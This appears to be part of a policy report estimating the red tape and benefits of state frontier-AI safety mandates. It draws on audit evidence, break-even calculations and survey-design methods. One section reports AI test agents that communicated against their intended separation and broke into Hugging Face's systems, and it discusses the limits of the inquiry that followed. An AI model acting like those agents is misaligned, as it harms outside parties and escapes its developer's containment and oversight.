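Duplicate reporting is avoidable whatever the laws do for safety, and a comparison of the three states' rules shows where it occurs. The table uses the California and Illinois texts, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026):

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
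| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
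| Equivalent federal rules | State may accept them for incident reports | Same, but New York gets a copy | State must accept those that qualify, for the whole Act |

Developers must report the same four things about an incident in all three states: its date, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The second and third reports therefore add nothing that the first couldn't provide. The summaries of internal risk also overlap, and a developer files 12 of them a year across the three states unless it arranges different schedules.

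Sending the same text to another address costs very little, though. Most of Developer A's $0.5 million pays for lawyers to check each filing against a slightly different legal test. Most of that cost would remain if the states shared a website but kept three sets of rules. To save the full amount, the states would need to agree on one form, one trigger and one definition, or accept each other's.

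California's SB 53 even has two definitions of a critical safety incident. Under the reporting rules, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The whistleblower rules also count a theft that leads to property damage, and they cover models below the frontier threshold. If a thief used stolen weights to empty bank accounts without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft, but it would still need the second definition to work out which employees the whistleblower rules protect. The time lawyers spend reconciling the two definitions does nothing for safety. To choose one, legislators would need some view of what the reports and protections are worth, because the broader definition would bring in more reports and the narrower one would protect fewer people.

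Different deadlines involve the same kind of choice. Developer A can write one report within 72 hours and send it to California early, so California's longer deadline makes no difference to it. Moving every state to 15 days would reduce the rush. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that even 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts. But a later report gives officials less time to act, and the laws already allow developers to file corrections. The same groups called the quarterly summaries unnecessary, but whether they are depends on what officials do with them.

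Missing standards cause a third kind of avoidable cost, which is doing the same work twice. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, Toffaletti (2025) counted 15 published standards out of the 45 planned for the EU's AI Act, ten months before the high-risk rules were then due to apply. He warned that firms would have to "guess at compliance and risk costly rework", but gave no estimate of the rework. He heads a trade association for small technology firms and was arguing for a delay, which the EU has since granted.

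The same thing could happen in Illinois if Developer A organised its records for a first audit in 2028 and the accounting profession published a different standard a year later. The cost of reorganising the records would be red tape if the auditor learned nothing more from the new versions than from the old ones. Publishing the standard before the deadline would prevent that waste without reducing safety. Postponing the audit would also prevent it, but would delay any benefit from the audit. Developer A's ledger includes no rework costs, though a real company's might.

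### What a federal rule could replace

A single federal report could, in principle, end the duplication between states. All three laws provide for this, but on different terms. California's emergency office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies in California. New York's regulator may do the same, but the developer must send New York a copy of each federal report when filing it.

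Illinois sets a stricter condition but gives developers broader relief. Its agency must designate the federal rules that qualify, and a rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the Illinois Act's. A developer that follows a designated rule counts as complying with the entire Act, including the framework and the disclosure statement.

Suppose the federal government required incident reports within 72 hours but no audits. If California and New York both accepted the federal rule as equivalent to their own, Developer A would file one federal report, copy it to New York and prepare a separate one for Illinois. It would have to satisfy two legal tests instead of three, or four if neither state accepted the rule. All three states would still require quarterly summaries, because California and New York accept federal equivalents only for incident reports.

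No federal rule is close to meeting the Illinois condition yet. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary. Latham & Watkins thinks a later federal framework with audits, incident reports and risk assessments might qualify. Even then, much of the cost of the Illinois audit would move to the federal one.

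The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, went further. It would have counted developers as compliant if they agreed to follow the EU's safety and security requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. But it would also have protected compliant developers from liability for critical harms they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly. A state can accept another government's paperwork without reducing safety, but limiting developers' liability might reduce it.

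States could also cooperate without the federal government. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would help states that have no reporting law. It wouldn't save Developer A much under the present laws, because California and Illinois each require the developer to report to the state's own officials, and the duties in both laws explicitly apply on top of any others.

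The overlap could also shrink if the states' requirements diverge, which would be worse for developers. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027. A developer that can use one framework for all three states today might need three versions in a few years.

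### The limits on Developer A's red tape

These figures set a lower and an upper limit on how much of Developer A's cost is red tape. The lower limit is the $0.5 million for duplicate filings, provided that one shared filing would give every regulator the information it gets now. If the states kept some of their separate legal tests and the shared filing saved only half of the lawyers' time, the lower limit would be $0.25 million. The governments would also have to pay to run the shared system, which would reduce the net saving.

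The $0.3 million of state-specific framework work may contain more waste, but it doesn't belong in the lower limit. Illinois's machine-readable format, for example, is meant to make developers' claims easier to verify. If outside researchers use it for that, the cost of producing it isn't red tape.

The upper limit is the attributable cost of $4.4 million. If the mandates did no good at all, governments could repeal them without losing any public benefit, and Developer A would save everything that the laws had added. It couldn't save more, because it would go on spending the other $5.6 million by choice. So:

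$0.5 million ≤ red tape ≤ $4.4 million

Red tape could be anywhere from 11 to 100 percent of the attributable cost. The Canadian owners' average answer of 35 percent would give $1.5 million if applied to the attributable cost and $3.5 million if applied to the full bill. Both amounts fall within the limits, and neither can be checked against the ledger.

The upper limit is also uncertain because the baseline is. If Developer A would have halved its voluntary work without the law, the limit rises to $7.2 million. Counting any revenue lost to delayed launches, which the ledger omits, would also raise it.

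The $3.9 million between the limits consists of the audit ($2.0 million), additional evaluations ($1.0 million), framework work ($0.5 million) and incident monitoring ($0.4 million). If the audit were useless and everything else were worth keeping, red tape would be $2.5 million. If the audit worked but the additional evaluations only repeated tests the company already ran, it would be $1.5 million. Developer A could not determine which is true even from perfect records of its hours and invoices, because that depends on what the audits and evaluations find and what harm they prevent.

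## Setting the cost of audits and reports against their benefits

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois Act, but there is evidence on the costs and benefits of an older audit mandate, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 concerns internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. Section 404(a) requires the managers of publicly traded companies to assess these controls every year, and Section 404(b) requires many of those companies to pay an outside auditor to check the assessment.

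In the Illinois audit, too, an outsider hired by the company examines its procedures. But accounting has an oversight board that sets the standard and inspects the auditors, and thousands of companies have been through the process. Faulty accounts also come to light every year, so researchers can count them.

### What internal-control audits cost

Companies began complying in 2004, and the work turned out to cost far more than they had expected. In 2007 regulators cut back the auditing standard and gave managers guidance on what to check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, then surveyed finance executives to see whether costs had fallen. In its *Study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Section 404*, the SEC (2009) gave these figures for companies that had to comply with both parts:

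| Cost per company | Year before the reforms | Year after | Expected for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, mean | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | $2.03 million |
| Total, median | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | $0.91 million |
| Outside vendors (not the auditor), mean | $438,000 | $311,000 | $222,000 |

About 35 percent of the companies responded, compared with around 5 percent in most other surveys on section 404. SEC staff followed up with a random sample of companies that might not have answered otherwise, and found that their typical answers didn't differ significantly from those of companies that volunteered. They also compared the audit fees companies reported with those in official filings and found only small differences. CFIB's red-tape reports describe no similar checks.

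The staff valued employees' time at $121 an hour but could not verify the hours, because many companies kept no separate record of them. Financial Executives International, an association whose own cost surveys go back to 2005, used $50. If staff time made up half of the $2.33 million, the lower rate would reduce the total to about $1.65 million, even with the same survey answers.

The baseline was also uncertain. An earlier law already required companies to maintain effective controls, but some had probably neglected them and caught up only when section 404 forced them to report. The SEC left open whether the cost of catching up belonged to section 404, but noted that an analyst who includes it must also count the better controls as a benefit.

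The 2007 reforms were an unusually direct test for red tape because regulators removed work they considered unnecessary. The mean cost fell by $540,000, or 19 percent. SEC staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other people who rely on company accounts, most of whom said the benefits had not changed much over time. If they were right, a good part of that $540,000 had been spent for no benefit. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, since companies get faster with practice. But companies in their second year of audits paid significantly less after the reforms than second-year companies had paid before, which practice can't explain. Among first-year companies, the difference could be due to chance. The impressions of 30 people are also weak evidence that the public lost nothing.

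*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), provides later figures. Surveys by the consulting firm Protiviti show that companies' internal compliance costs stayed fairly flat from 2016 to 2023. In the 2023 survey, these costs averaged $1.0 million to $1.3 million for companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, excluding the auditor's fee. The GAO also found that, among 98 companies that had recently lost an exemption from the outside audit, total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it, and by another $47,000 the year after.

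Some of the people the GAO interviewed disagreed that costs were flat. A member of one company's audit committee said auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and the fee had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed evolving requirements from the oversight board, but the board's officials said the standard hadn't changed since 2007. This is only one company's account, but it suggests that an audit can become more expensive even when the text of the standard stays the same.

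### What happened at companies without the audit

In the SEC's survey, 73 percent of executives said section 404 had improved their internal controls, and 48 percent said it had made them better at preventing and detecting fraud. Most saw no effect on investors' confidence in their accounts, and most of those who answered an optional question thought the costs exceeded the benefits. But the lenders and analysts the SEC interviewed generally said the rule had increased their confidence, a benefit that a survey of companies alone would have missed.

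Researchers have learned more by comparing companies that had to comply with similar ones that didn't. At first, companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay complying with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies just below that threshold were otherwise much like those just above it, so Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared the two groups, concentrating on companies with between $50 million and $100 million of such shares. He found that section 404 led companies to report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but on balance reduced the market value of small firms.

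Share prices reflect the benefits investors expect from a rule as well as its cost, so Iliev's result captures more than a cost survey could. But it leaves out effects on people who don't own the company's shares, such as investors in other firms who gain when the whole market becomes more trustworthy. Some companies deliberately stayed under the $75 million line in the early years, which makes the firms above and below it less comparable. The result also comes from small firms in the most expensive years. Gates and Leuschner (2007), in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, reviewed other early research and found qualified support for the view that the Act had initially hurt small firms.

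The Illinois Act also sets a $500 million revenue threshold, but there are too few frontier developers on either side of it for this kind of comparison.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated the effects of some exempt companies' failure to disclose weak controls. The unrepaired weaknesses lowered these companies' operating performance by $719 million, and the lack of disclosure delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. A cost survey would have recorded only the savings in audit fees.

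Adding the two losses together would be a mistake. A delayed fall in price mostly moves money from people who bought the shares at too high a price to people who sold them before the fall. Part of the fall also presumably reflects the same poor performance already counted in the other loss. That leaves a loss of $719 million against savings of $388 million, and the comparison is sensitive to what the savings include. If exempt companies saved another $388 million in staff time and consultants' fees, their savings would total $776 million, slightly more than the loss.

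In 2020 the SEC exempted a group of companies with less than $100 million in revenue from the outside audit. McCallen and colleagues compared them with companies that still had to comply and found no significant difference in the weaknesses managers reported or in the quality of the accounts. The SEC cited their working paper in May 2026 when it proposed to exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60 percent of those now covered. But the companies exempted in 2020 had been audited recently, and the SEC expects controls to weaken only gradually after an exemption. Accounting practice has also changed since the years Ge and colleagues studied, so both results could be right.

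Fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies chose to buy the audit in 2024. The SEC infers that most of them judged it not worth the money, but warns that companies may ignore benefits to people outside the firm. The same problem limits CFIB's question.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that the SEC's proposal would reach far beyond small companies. GE Vernova, whose publicly held shares are worth $144 billion, would become exempt because it has reported separately for less than five years. He also called the evidence that lower compliance costs lead more companies to list their shares "mixed at best".

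*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed a decade of research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concluded that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have risen, but the evidence that the Act had caused the rise was weak. It also concluded that nobody could say whether society had gained on balance. That research drew on yearly data from thousands of companies. Researchers who study AI audits will have perhaps a dozen companies and should expect a less certain answer.

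### Possible benefits of AI audits and incident reports

Supporters of AI mandates hope that auditors will find faults. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical when companies check their own work, and that much of the relevant detail has to stay confidential, so public documents can't resolve those doubts. In accounting, auditors often miss problems. The GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned in time about the controls of 34 percent of them and had given the other 66 percent a favourable opinion. In a separate study of 127 frauds, auditors had reported weak controls beforehand in 36. These auditors worked to an established standard, which the first AI auditors may not have.

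Counting the faults that auditors find also understates the effect of an audit, because a developer that expects one may run the tests it promised, leaving no fault to find. But an auditor may also report no faults because it is incompetent, and Illinois officials will have trouble distinguishing the two cases if they have only the published summaries.

Incident reports could speed up the response to an accident, but only after someone notices it. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5 percent). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the rest. Among the incidents serious enough for the EU's reporting rule, they found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9 percent.

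Those figures probably make developers look worse than they are. A problem that a company catches and fixes quietly may never enter a public database. Software searched news reports for words about monitoring and reporting, so a report that a company filed confidentially would count as missing. The EU's high-risk duties also don't apply until December 2027, so most of these companies had no such duty. Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to their finding that 87.5 percent of internally detected incidents fully or partly met the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. But they used how an incident was detected as one of their signs of monitoring, so the method itself creates part of the gap.

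Reports could also spread lessons from one developer to others. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for AI because even well-designed safety rules will not prevent every serious accident, and officials need to learn which harms occur in practice. California's law allows its officials to pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A rival developer with the same weakness benefits only if those officials also publish enough detail for it to act on. The frontier reporting laws are too new to show whether officials will do so.

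Public trust is the benefit with the least direct evidence for AI. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to encourage investment and wider use. In accounting, the SEC cites a study of companies that had reported weak controls and then received a clean opinion from their auditor. The return shareholders demanded fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the announcement of the clean opinion, which makes it cheaper to raise money. But trust helps the public only when a company deserves it. If AI auditors also gave a favourable opinion to two thirds of the companies that later turned out to have serious problems, some customers would rely on systems they would otherwise have avoided.

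### New York City's bias-audit law

A mandate can't deliver any of these benefits at companies that don't follow it. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

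The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer uses no such software, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

Suppose that 200 of the 391 employers used tools the law was meant to cover, and that each audit prevented $100,000 worth of unfair rejections (the 200 and the $100,000 are invented). Full compliance would be worth $20 million a year, and 18 audits would be worth $1.8 million. The real benefit might be lower still, because employers with badly biased software have the most reason to avoid an audit. A cost survey of the 200 would show that the law cost very little, because 182 would report spending nothing on audits.

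The frontier AI laws cover a few large companies, and New York and Illinois require those companies to register. A regulator will therefore notice if one of them publishes no framework. Incident reporting leaves more room for evasion or honest error, because the developer is the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. After the first sign of misbehaviour, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

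California's SB 53 was in force at the time of the break-in, but it didn't require OpenAI to report anything. As Goyal and colleagues explain, the law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, and it happened during an evaluation. A survey that measured only cost would have counted the reporting rule as a success here because it cost OpenAI almost nothing, even though the public got no benefit from it.

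Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, Hugging Face's analysis and an outside investigation that OpenAI invited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the investigation's terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI chose the range of dates they could examine. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the researchers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

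OpenAI was more open than these terms required. It invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but they write that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing. An investigator appointed by law wouldn't have needed to worry about being invited again.

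The investigation also provides a rare cost figure. The researchers used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly because they had far too many records to read without AI. At a hypothetical $2,000 per researcher per day, their combined 18 days on site would have cost $36,000. An estimate based on auditors' hours would therefore leave out the computing, which would make up more than 90 percent of the total.

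A broader rule could have covered the break-in, for instance by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, including during a test. Filling in the form would cost little, but finding the events would cost more, because a frontier developer runs many tests and would have to check what its models did in each one. A report wouldn't have helped Hugging Face that week, because OpenAI couldn't have reported what it hadn't yet noticed. The report could still have given officials a set of required facts and a reason to ask about the events outside the agreed scope.

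The Illinois audit might have missed the break-in too. Its auditor will have much wider access than the three researchers had, but will use it to check whether a developer followed its own framework and transparency rules. If the framework didn't mention test agents attacking outside companies, the auditor would have no promise to check. That gap may matter more as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

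### How much harm the mandates must prevent

Since nobody can yet estimate the benefit of the AI mandates, an analyst can instead calculate how large it would have to be. This is break-even analysis, which American officials have also used for counter-terrorism rules. For a single kind of disaster, the formula is:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss if the disaster happens

Imagine ten firms like Developer A. Each has an invented attributable cost of $4.4 million a year, after subtracting the work it would do anyway, so the mandates cost $44 million in total. For two sizes of disaster:

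- $44 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points
- $44 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.00044, or 0.044 percentage points

The state laws' threshold for catastrophic risk is $1 billion in property damage. The mandates would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that size from 10 percent to 5.6 percent. For a $100 billion disaster, they would break even by preventing one about every 2,300 years.

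A rule can't remove more risk than exists. If the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster is only 2 percent, the mandates can't break even on that disaster alone, even if they eliminate it. The next table shows what share of the risk they would have to remove:

| Yearly chance without the mandates | $1 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 4.4% | 0.44% |
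| 1% | Impossible | 44% | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | Impossible | Impossible | 44% |

The required benefit also depends on which cost the analyst uses. At Developer A's full cost of $10.0 million each, the ten firms would spend $100 million, and the mandates would have to cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 10 percentage points to break even. That figure would be too high if the firms would have done much of the work anyway. Eliminating duplicate filings, which cost each firm $0.5 million and prevent no harm, would lower the required reduction from 4.4 points to 3.9, making the mandates easier to justify without new evidence of their benefits.

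The mandates can pass the test as a package even if some parts aren't worth their cost. Suppose the mandates cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.5 percentage points. That is worth $50 million a year, more than the $44 million cost. But if the whole reduction came from the incident reports and extra evaluations, the firms would be wasting $20 million a year on audits. An analyst therefore has to test each duty separately. At $2.0 million per firm, the audits alone must cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.2 points to cover their cost.

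The calculation leaves out smaller benefits, such as an auditor finding ordinary faults before customers do. Including them would make the mandates easier to justify. The calculation also leaves out any revenue lost to delayed launches and what the states spend to run the system, except for the part they recover from developers.

### Who chooses the inputs

The cost in this example could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the loss differs by a factor of 100 between the two calculations, and there is no record of past AI disasters from which to estimate it. The result therefore depends largely on which loss is chosen. A trade association can use $1 billion, call a cut of 4.4 points implausible and conclude that the mandates are wasteful, while an advocate of stricter rules can use $100 billion and conclude that they are well worth the cost. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that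 experts also disagree about the probability of severe harm, so either side can find experts who agree with it.

Critics can reasonably object that this method would justify almost any rule. With a loss of $1 trillion, the required cut falls to 0.0044 percentage points, or about one disaster in 23,000 years. No study could detect an effect that small, so no evidence could count against the rule. A mandate that cost ten times as much would also pass. The audit would fail this test, however, if it increased the risk even very slightly, and it might do so. Every auditor who reads a developer's security records gives thieves another person to target, and NetChoice warned that audits would take money away from research.

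It helps to use the same inputs for every option. If officials assume a loss of $100 billion when assessing the Illinois audit, they should also assume it for the alternatives, such as spending the same $20 million on government testers or on a broader incident rule. A loss that large makes all of these look worthwhile, but the best option is still the one that removes the most risk per dollar.

An analyst can also break the claimed effect into steps that other people can dispute. For the audit, suppose that:

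- in any year there is a 20 percent chance that one of the ten developers has seriously departed from its framework;
- the auditor notices 34 percent of the time, as in the study of faulty company accounts;
- the developer then fixes the problem in time in half of those cases;
- a departure that nobody fixes leads to a disaster one time in 50.

Multiplying the four gives the cut in yearly probability:

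0.20 × 0.34 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.00068, or 0.068 percentage points

At $20 million a year, the audits would break even if the disaster cost about $29 billion. This figure is only an illustration, because three of these four inputs are invented and the other comes from a different industry. But the calculation is still useful because it shows which steps and numbers critics and supporters of the audits have to dispute or defend. Audit reports could eventually improve the estimates of how often developers depart from their frameworks and how often they correct the problem. Later incidents would reveal some of what auditors had missed. The chance that an uncorrected departure leads to a disaster would remain the hardest input to estimate, because most departures will probably cause no disaster and a single disaster would provide little evidence about the average risk.

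## A compliance-cost survey for AI developers

To test whether the Illinois audit breaks even, an analyst needs the cost of the audit separately from the cost of frameworks and incident reports. The published figures for AI rules are forecasts and the figures for Developer A are invented, so someone will have to ask real developers what they spend. The Canadian and European business surveys provide much of the method, but some of their steps would give badly wrong results for AI firms.

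### What carries over from business surveys

A survey of AI developers should ask about staff hours, outside fees and delay, as CFIB does. The question about fees needs the least change, because firms have invoices for them.

Staff hours are harder to measure. CFIB's average wages would undervalue a safety researcher's time, so an AI survey should value hours using the firm's own payroll data. The owner of a small firm can often answer for everyone, but at a frontier developer, the lawyers know how long the filings took and the researchers know how long the evaluations took. Each department would therefore have to fill in its own part, and someone would have to check that no two departments had counted the same work.

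CFIB estimates the cost of delay from payroll, which is a poor measure of what a developer loses when a model comes out late. An AI survey could ask for each model's planned and actual release dates and which task was finished last. If the lawyers approved the transparency report on Monday but engineers were fixing a security fault until Friday, the law did not delay the release.

CFIB scales up its survey answers by number of employees, which wouldn't work for AI developers. Suppose Developer A has 1,000 employees and another frontier developer belongs to a technology group with 150,000. Developer A's $10.0 million compliance cost comes to $10,000 per employee. At that rate, the estimate for the group would be $1.5 billion, even though it writes one framework and hires one auditor, just as Developer A does.

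The cost depends on how many firms, models and incidents the law covers, so an analyst should scale by those:

total cost = (firms × cost per firm) + (models × cost per model) + (incidents × cost per incident)

A firm needs one framework but a transparency report for each model, so its compliance cost depends partly on how many models it has. Firms and officials may disagree about that number. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a European car company whose employees create 300 apps a week on an in-house AI platform, and argues that the AI Act could treat each app as a new generative model. If that reading were right, the company's cost would depend almost entirely on the number of apps. A survey should therefore ask firms how they counted their models.

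CFIB's caps on fees would exclude real costs at the smallest firms and leave the largest unaffected. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), the full paper on the interviews with 23 AI providers, reports that one medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. At a firm of ten people, that would be €20,000 per employee. Bomal and Cruz limited professional fees to C$10,000 per employee a year, and a euro is worth more than a Canadian dollar, so their method would exclude more than half of the bill or drop the firm altogether. Developer A, with 1,000 employees, could spend C$10 million on fees before reaching the cap.

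CFIB caps survey answers because a single mistyped one can distort an average. An AI survey could catch such errors by asking for the invoice whenever an answer looks too high.

An AI survey should also separate required work from voluntary work, which the European Investment Bank counts together. Kilian and colleagues expect many companies without high-risk systems to follow the high-risk rules anyway, to reassure customers and reduce their own legal risk. The law would prompt that spending but not require it.

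### Two populations

Large frontier developers and small makers of high-risk systems differ too much to cover in one survey, since an average across both groups would not describe either one accurately.

There may be only about ten large frontier developers, so a survey should ask all of them. If they all answer, there is no sampling error, but a single refusal can make the total very uncertain. Suppose nine firms report an average attributable cost of $4 million and the tenth refuses to answer. If its cost could be anywhere from $4 million to $40 million, the total is between $40 million and $76 million.

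Each firm also has far more influence on the result than a Canadian shop owner has on CFIB's. If ten developers each spend $4.4 million and one of them doubles its answer, the average rises by 10 percent. If one typical owner among CFIB's 2,230 did the same, the average would rise by less than 0.05 percent. Developers know that legislators will read the result. A company that opposes the audit gains from a high figure, while one that endorsed the Illinois law, as OpenAI did, may prefer a low one.

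If only two developers report paying for a certain kind of test, each can subtract its own figure from the published total and learn what its rival spent, even if the survey removes firms' names. The organisation running the survey could limit published totals to duties for which at least five firms reported a cost and no firm accounted for more than half the total. In a survey of ten firms, that rule would leave some gaps in the tables.

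Who runs the survey matters too. Lees (2025), in *Beyond the tax bill*, a study of tax compliance costs in Uganda, notes that firms may distort their answers if the tax authority runs the survey and they fear it will use them for enforcement. A developer would have the same worry about an attorney general who can fine it $1 million. A trade association would have an interest in the result. A national statistics office or a university would be a better choice, provided the law stopped it from passing individual answers to regulators.

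Small makers of high-risk systems are numerous enough to sample, but hard to find. Kilian and colleagues cite an assumption that between 10 and 20 percent of European AI companies make such systems. According to Lees, postal and online surveys of compliance costs typically get answers from 5 to 10 percent of the firms they contact. To get 400 completed questionnaires, taking the middle of both ranges, a researcher would need to contact:

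400 ÷ (0.15 × 0.075) = about 35,600 AI companies

That is almost half of the roughly 74,000 companies that the European Commission assumed develop AI in the EU. Interviewing in person would reduce the number needed. Lees cites face-to-face surveys of businesses' attitudes to tax in Eswatini and Rwanda, in which 40 and 65 percent took part. At a 40 percent response rate, the researcher would need to approach about 6,700 companies, though each interview would cost more.

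The sample should include enough firms from industries with and without earlier product rules. Kilian and colleagues found that medical companies could draw on their experience with device regulation, whereas education companies had nothing similar. The sample should also include firms that don't know whether the high-risk rules apply to them, because finding out costs money even if the rules turn out not to apply. A maker of engineering simulations told the interviewers that it wasn't sure how the law would classify its software once customers used it to control operations as well as to design them.

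Some firms avoid the cost of compliance by abandoning a project. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production lines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. It developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, looked at what the AI Act would require, and abandoned the project. This is an anecdote from a lobby group, but a survey of products on the market would miss such cases. Researchers would have to ask AI companies which projects they had dropped, and what reasons besides compliance had contributed.

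### What tax surveys reveal about errors

Tax compliance costs also consist largely of staff time and advisers' fees, and economists have tested how reliably firms report them. The wording of a survey question can change the reported cost by more than most reforms would change the actual cost.

Eichfelder and Hechtner (2018), in *Tax Compliance Costs*, found that the time period in a survey question affected the costs businesses reported. Businesses asked for a yearly figure reported costs about 39 percent lower, on average, than businesses asked for a monthly one, which means the monthly figures were about 65 percent higher on the same basis. For small businesses, the gap was as large as 53 percent lower for yearly figures, or 112 percent higher for monthly ones. A small AI company that reported €100,000 for the year might therefore have reported the equivalent of €212,000 if the survey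 had asked about a month.

*Compliance cost estimates*, an earlier version of the study, put the largest effect even higher, at 68 percent downward or 211 percent upward. It also found some evidence that the period mattered more for staff time than for outside fees, which makes sense because people have to estimate hours from memory but can look up a bill.

People forget small tasks over a year, but a question about one month can catch an unusually busy month or miss a yearly task. A survey of AI developers should match the period to the duty by asking about the last audit, the last model release and the last quarterly summary. It should then multiply each answer by how often the event occurred.

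Lees tested a different choice, between one question about the total cost and a list of questions about its parts. Nearly 2,000 Ugandan firms answered both, in random order. The average was 8.3 million shillings from the single question and 6.7 million from the list. Individual firms' two answers often differed by much more than these averages did, and only about a fifth of firms gave two answers within 20 percent of each other.

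Firms that saw the list first gave totals closer to their itemised answers. Seeing the single question first had no significant effect on the itemised answers. That is a good reason to put detailed questions first, though it doesn't prove the detailed answers are accurate. A list can remind people of forgotten work, but it can also lead them to count the same hour twice.

Itemised costs can also be hard for firms to report. When Lees tried out questions about the time spent on each tax, many firms couldn't answer, because they handled all their taxes together. AI developers would have the same difficulty if a survey asked how long they spent on California's law and then on New York's. They could more easily give the cost of a piece of work, such as writing the framework, and then say which laws required it.

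The measured cost also depends on what firms would do without the requirement. Lees asked firms to report time on general bookkeeping separately, since many would keep accounts even without taxes. Including that time raised the average cost of staff time by about a quarter. The effect could be larger for frontier developers, because evaluations are useful to them in many ways besides compliance.

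In eight random samples of Belgian businesses, Eichfelder and Hechtner found no significant evidence that low response rates had biased the estimates of compliance costs. Firms with high costs may reply to complain, or may refuse because the survey is more paperwork, and these tendencies might partly cancel out. Eichfelder, Kegels and Schorn report in *Tax compliance costs*, a 2010 conference presentation, that older studies disagree about whether nonresponse biases estimates. The Belgian result is also not a reason to trust CFIB's survey, whose respondents had already chosen to join a lobby group, or a survey of ten developers.

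Eichfelder and colleagues point out that firms have an incentive to exaggerate their compliance costs to pressure politicians, but cite evidence of both overestimates and underestimates. In their German data, firms that felt more burdened also reported much higher costs. Feeling burdened may have led firms to overstate their costs, or high costs may have made them feel burdened.

Their Belgian results are just as hard to interpret. Firms that said officials' information didn't suit their needs reported costs about 26 percent higher than other firms, after allowing for size and for their other ratings of the administration. Poor information could cause that much extra work, since somebody has to find out what the rules mean. Or frustrated managers may remember more hours than the work took. Researchers can't separate these explanations without a record of hours that doesn't depend on memory.

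### A proposed questionnaire

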